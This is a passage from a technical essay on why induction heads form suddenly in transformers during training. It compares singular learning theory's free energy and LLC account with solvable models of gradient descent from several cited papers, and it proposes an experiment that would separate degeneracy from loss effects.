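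The experiments support the claim that susceptibilities can find data on which a structure depends, although for the induction circuit, counting repeats might work equally well. Changing the data cannot establish that degeneracy causes the structure to form, because it alters the losses, the gradients and the LLCs at the same time.

In the condition with weight 0, strong repeats don't count in the loss, so the induction circuit no longer reduces it by much. The free energy formula then predicts that the switch will happen very late or never, but so does any theory in which networks learn what lowers their loss. None of these experiments tests the formula's distinctive prediction, that a higher LLC alone would delay the switch.

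An experiment could do so by leaving the text alone and adding some extra adjustable numbers, z₁ to z_m, to the model. The loss would gain a term

g · a · (z₁² + … + z_m²)

where a is a constant and g is a smooth switch that stays at 0 until a head's prefix-matching score passes a threshold and then rises to 1. Without the circuit, the extra numbers have no effect and add nothing to the LLC. With the circuit, the loss is lowest when they are all zero, and each adds 1/2 to the LLC. A hundred of them would raise it by 50 while leaving the lowest loss in each region unchanged.

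Induction heads would probably form later in such a model, but the delay alone would prove little, because the extra numbers start at random values and the new term also penalises the circuit until training brings them down to zero. Varying the constant a separates the two effects, since it changes the size of the penalty but not the exact LLC. Replacing the squares with fourth powers lowers each number's contribution to the LLC from 1/2 to 1/4, and a different constant can keep the starting penalty the same. For example, z² and 100z⁴ both equal 0.01 when z starts at 0.1.

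Experimenters could train many models with different powers and constants, predicting beforehand when each should form induction heads. If the onset followed the local learning coefficient (LLC) across a wide range of constants, that would be good evidence that degeneracy affects when the heads form. If the onset followed only the size of the penalty and how quickly training removed it, the LLC would indicate the onset without affecting it.

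## Explanations of the sudden change that do not use singular learning theory

Several groups have explained the sudden formation of induction heads without referring to degeneracy. They choose an artificial task and simplify the network until they can calculate how gradient descent builds the circuit, or at least reproduce the process with a few adjustable parameters. In most of these models, the circuit forms late because the loss stays almost flat in the directions that lead to it until part of the circuit exists.

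### A simpler solution that comes first

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman et al. (2024) trained two-layer attention-only transformers on sequences drawn from an alphabet of two or three symbols. Each sequence came from its own Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. These probabilities differ between sequences, so the model has to estimate them by counting what followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol. An induction head can do this by averaging over many continuations instead of copying one.

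The models began by giving every symbol the same probability. They soon learned to use the frequency of single symbols (unigrams) in the sequence, and the loss settled on a long plateau. The loss then fell suddenly as the models learned to use pairs of symbols (bigrams). The loss of one-layer models never had this second drop. When the next symbol depended on the two before it, a model with three heads per layer went through four stages.

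To find out why the network learns unigrams before bigrams, Edelman and colleagues reduced it to a vector v, which sets how far back to look, and a matrix W, which sets which symbols count as a match. The model counts unigrams if v selects the current position and every entry of W is equal, and bigrams if v selects the previous position and W is the identity matrix. Starting from uniform values, the first step of gradient descent pushes W towards the identity but v towards the current position, the position suited to unigrams. The entry of v for the previous position becomes the largest only on the second step, because its gradient depends on W having already moved.

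The calculation gives an order and a reason for it, but no formula for the length of the plateau. The reduced model also spent little or no time on the unigram solution, so it reproduces the plateau poorly. However, it made the unexpected prediction that while the circuit forms, v also grows at three, five and other odd distances back, which are useless for the task. Full transformers showed the same pattern shortly before the drop, and this counts as new content by Lakatos's standard.

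Edelman and colleagues also trained models on chains in which unigram frequencies carry no information. These models learned bigrams much faster, without a long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain. The unigram solution therefore seems to delay the better bigram solution.

The free energy formula makes the same prediction. Suppose that three solutions have losses of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 and LLCs of 0, 5 and 15. The most complex solution overtakes the middle one at about 650 samples. Without the middle one, the most complex solution would overtake the simplest at about 460. The experiment is good evidence that simple solutions delay more complex ones, but it doesn't favor either account over the other.

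### Parts that depend on one another

*The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) uses a task in which the model sees eight items, each followed by a label, and then has to label one more item of a class it has already seen. The network has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a classifier. There are 32 possible labels, so guessing gives an accuracy of 1/32.

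Accuracy first rose slowly to about 1/8 as the network learned to guess among the labels in its context. It then jumped to 100%. At the same time, each label began to attend to the item before it, and the final item began to attend to the correct label.

Reddy tested whether the slow phase was necessary by replacing the attention layers with a model that has three adjustable numbers, which set the strength of previous-token attention, the strength of matching, and a general tendency to attend to labels. This model made the same sudden jump, even with the general tendency fixed at zero. The jump therefore doesn't require learning to attend to labels in general first.

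The version with two numbers also reproduced how the outcome depends on the data. More classes, more repeats of a class within a context, and more variation within a class all favour in-context learning over memorisation.

Reddy attributes the suddenness to three nested logits, the scores that a network converts into probabilities. The network learns the logits in sequence, and because each feeds into the next, the loss landscape has cliffs. Singh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by clamping activations. But Reddy chose the model's parameters to match a circuit that researchers already understood, and did not show that gradient descent would reduce a full network to those parameters.

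### A worked example with a formula for the delay

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, supply much of that missing step. In their task, the input is N items, each followed by its label, and then a query that repeats one of the items. The network has two attention layers and a linear output. They prove that if all weights start at zero, the data have no preferred direction, and each training step uses the whole data distribution, the weights can move in only 19 directions, however large the network is.

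In experiments, only three of the 19 parameters grew large. These were a, the strength of previous-token attention; b, the strength of matching; and c, how strongly the network outputs what it retrieves. When the researchers froze the other 16, the circuit formed slightly sooner.

For the three-number model they derive the loss exactly, assuming that all the vectors are at right angles and that the query always repeats the last item:

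p = e^a / (e^a + 2N − 2)

s = e^(b·p)

loss = c²·(s² + 2N − 1)/(s + 2N − 1)² − 2c·s/(s + 2N − 1) + 1

Here p is the share of the correct label's attention that goes to the item before it. The share of the query's attention that goes to the correct label is s/(s + 2N − 1).

Training starts at a = b = c = 0, where the loss is 1. While a and b are still near zero, s is about 1, and gradient descent in very small steps gives

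dc/dt = (1 − c)/N

so c approaches 1 in a time proportional to N. The network now outputs the average of everything in its context. Since this average includes the correct label, the loss falls slightly, to 1 − 1/(2N), which is 0.995 for N = 100. This is the plateau.

During the plateau, when N is large, the other two numbers follow approximately

db/dt = e^a / (2N²)

da/dt = b · db/dt

Both layers still spread their attention over about 2N positions, and each contributes a factor of N to the delay. At first a barely moves, because better previous-token attention is useless until the second layer makes use of it. The second equation gives a = b²/2, and putting this into the first gives

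db/dt = e^(b²/2) / (2N²)

b grows faster as it gets larger. Under this equation, the drop comes at a time of about 2.5N². For N = 100, the plateau lasts about 25,000 units of time and the fall takes fewer than 100. The data and the training settings stay the same throughout.

The factor of 2.5 comes from the large-N approximation. Muşat and colleagues prove that c, b and a always pass 1/2 in that order, and that the whole circuit takes time proportional to N² to form. Their simulations follow the quadratic curve.

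In the solvable model, the matching strength b grows before the previous-token strength a, yet the attention patterns appear in the same order as in the language model, where previous-token heads formed before induction heads. The two orders can differ because head scores measure attention, which depends on both layers. With N = 100, when the correct label gives half its attention to the item before it, the query gives the correct label only about 3%. By the time the query gives the correct label half its attention, the label gives the item before it about 90%.

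The hidden growth of b may also correspond to the early rise in Hoogland and colleagues' K-composition scores, but the spacing does not match. In the solvable model, both attention patterns develop almost entirely in the last 2% of the time before the drop, whereas LM3 alone lasted 2,000 steps. This may be because previous-token heads also help with common phrases in real text, so they can form before induction does.

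The effect of context length is a more serious problem. In the solvable model, doubling the number of pairs quadruples the time, but in the formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to language models, doubling the sequence length reduces the number of steps by about a third. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the solvable model learns from a single query, while a language model learns from its predictions at every position, and longer sequences contain more repetition. Muşat and colleagues suggest that the time may depend on an effective context length, which is shorter when related items occur close together. Until someone can measure that length in ordinary text, the quadratic law can't be used to predict when a language model will develop induction heads.

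### A race against memorisation

Nguyen and Reddy (*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, 2024) derive when a simpler form of in-context learning emerges. Each token in their task contains both an item and its label, so a single layer can find the match without a previous-token head. The training set contains a fixed number of pairs, K, so the network can also succeed by memorising them.

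They treat memorisation and matching as separate parts whose outputs add up. If m is the strength of matching and w the strength with which the head passes on the label, then early in training

dm/dt = (u/N) · w · e^m

dw/dt = (u/N) · (e^m − k·w)

where k is between 0 and 1, and u is the average probability that the memorising part gives to the wrong label. As memorisation improves, u shrinks and matching is learned more slowly. If memorisation becomes nearly perfect first, the network never learns to match.

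In Nguyen and Reddy's one-layer transformer, this happened when K was far below about 10,000. Near that threshold, runs that differed only in their random initialization ended up with one solution or the other. Nguyen and Reddy explain this variation by showing that the time needed to learn matching depends exponentially on the initial values of m and w.

With u held constant, the delay is proportional to N, compared with N² for the two-layer circuit. The extra factor of N arises because the two-layer circuit must also learn previous-token attention. The race matters less for a language model that sees fresh text at every step, but it suggests why training repeatedly on the same text might harm induction heads.

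### Plateaus as nearly flat points

Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, explain why training pauses at particular solutions. They extend the Markov chain task so that each symbol can depend on any fixed number of earlier ones. They prove that weight settings using too few of those earlier symbols are near-stationary points, where the gradient of the loss is almost zero.

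The gradient is zero for a model that predicts correctly on average given the current symbol alone, even if the true process also depends on the previous symbol. The model's predictions are wrong for individual sequences, but for each current symbol they are correct on average over the possible previous ones. At this setting, the effect of a small weight change on the predictions also depends only on the current symbol, so the improvements on some sequences cancel the harm on others.

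At this point, the heads that could attend further back contribute nothing, and the second layer does not use their output. As in the other models, changing only the heads or only the second layer brings almost no benefit.

In an experiment with five symbols and sequences of 32 symbols, a network with two first-layer heads behaved as the theorem suggests. Both heads first spread their attention evenly. On the next plateau, both attended to the previous symbol. One of them then switched to the symbol two positions back, and the loss dropped again.

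The theorem holds in the limit of infinitely long sequences and very large weights. Varre and colleagues explain why training plateaus and at what loss, but they do not derive how long a plateau lasts.

### Several phases with a different circuit in each

The number of phases can also depend on the task. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, labelled the same items differently in each of three tasks. The model saw four labelled examples from one task and had to label an item that wasn't among them, so it could not copy the answer and had to work out which task it was in.

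| Phase | Accuracy | What the network uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–40% | The query alone, with memorised labels |
| 2 | About 75% | The query and the labels in the context |
| 3 | 100% | Each item paired with its label |

Labels without their items may look useless, but they help to rule out answers. Suppose that there are only two tasks, that each item has its own label within a task, and that the memorised labels for the query are "red" and "blue". If "red" is already attached to another item in the context, the answer must be "blue". With K items and four examples, the other candidate label appears with probability 4/(K − 1). The expected accuracy is then

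1/2 + 2/(K − 1)

which is 79% for 8 items and 56% for 32. Models restricted to this circuit matched the predicted values almost exactly. Minegishi and colleagues therefore derive the height of a plateau, though not its length.

A single task produced only one phase, as in earlier work on induction heads, while two or more tasks usually produced all three. The middle phase disappeared when there were many items, because labels alone then rule out very little. When items of the same class varied too much to memorise, the network learned the final circuit directly.

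Adding a second attention head made the accuracy curve much smoother because the heads developed different circuits in parallel, but their attention patterns still changed abruptly. This supports the stage account's general idea that distinct changes can occur inside the network while the curve stays smooth. It also shows that the number of visible stages depends on the data and the architecture. Minegishi and colleagues found a similar division of labour between early and late layers in GPT2-XL, a larger pretrained model, but they examined only the finished model, so they could not check for phases in its training.

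### The two kinds of account side by side

| Question | Solvable models | Singular learning account |
|---|---|---|
| Why is the change abrupt? | Each part speeds up the learning of the others | The odds between regions depend exponentially on free energy |
| Why does it happen then? | The slope near the starting point sets the delay | Losses and LLCs set the sample size, but nothing converts it to training steps |
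| Why in this order? | A part improves little until another part uses its output | Each switch gains less per unit of LLC than the last |
| What if the data change? | Quantitative predictions for context length and memorisation | An earlier switch if the circuit becomes more useful |
| Does it apply to natural text? | No derivation so far | Researchers can estimate the LLC on it directly |

The solvable models are better for answering the first three questions, because researchers can use them to derive the change from gradient descent and identify the parts involved. They meet Craver's requirement for a mechanism and, within their own tasks, Woodward's requirement for dependence. But their designers already knew what the finished circuit looked like and chose tasks that need little besides that circuit. A language model learns thousands of patterns at once, and nobody can describe its loss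 with just three numbers.

An LLC estimate requires no knowledge of the circuit, and on real text it marked the start of LM3. It is therefore more useful for finding changes in networks that nobody understands yet.

### Whether they conflict

The accounts differ on the cause of the delay. In the free energy formula, a learner stays with the simpler solution because it has too little data to justify a more complex one. Muşat and colleagues calculate each step from the whole data distribution, so a shortage of data cannot be the cause. A Bayesian learner with unlimited data would adopt the circuit immediately, while gradient descent still forms it only after a time of about 2.5N².

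Treating training steps as samples does not explain the wait in the three-parameter model. Its LLC is at most 3/2, and the circuit removes nearly all of the loss, so the formula's main terms favour the circuit after a few samples, whatever the value of N. A full-sized network could behave differently, since its parameter count grows with N in this setting. There may also be a Bayesian switch between the same two solutions, as the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis requires, but in the three-parameter model it would not explain the wait.

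Degeneracy still contributes to the delay in this model, through the gradient, with no need for a posterior. When b = 0, changing a has no effect on the loss, which is degeneracy in exactly the theory's sense. The gradient in that direction is therefore zero, which is why a hardly moves at first.

The near-stationary points of Varre and colleagues could provide a more general link. If training pauses where the gradient almost vanishes, the slope would disturb LLC estimates much less there, which would help explain why the estimates stay stable during training. This also fits Chen and Murfet's effective distribution, since a model that has learned only bigrams is near a minimum for text in which each token depends only on the one before it.

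The link is incomplete because training eventually leaves these points by going downhill, so they are not minima and the usual definition of the LLC does not cover them. A nearly flat point also does not have to be degenerate, since an ordinary saddle is flat at its centre but curved in every direction around it.

The Markov chain task would be a good test of the combination, because its plateaus and their losses are known in advance. Researchers could estimate the LLC throughout training, apply Hoogland and colleagues' rule for finding boundaries, and check whether it separates the unigram and bigram solutions. They could then train on chains with uninformative unigram frequencies, where the boundary between those solutions should disappear. They could also estimate the LLC for a two-head version of Minegishi and colleagues' network, to see whether it shows changes that are not visible in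 the accuracy curve.
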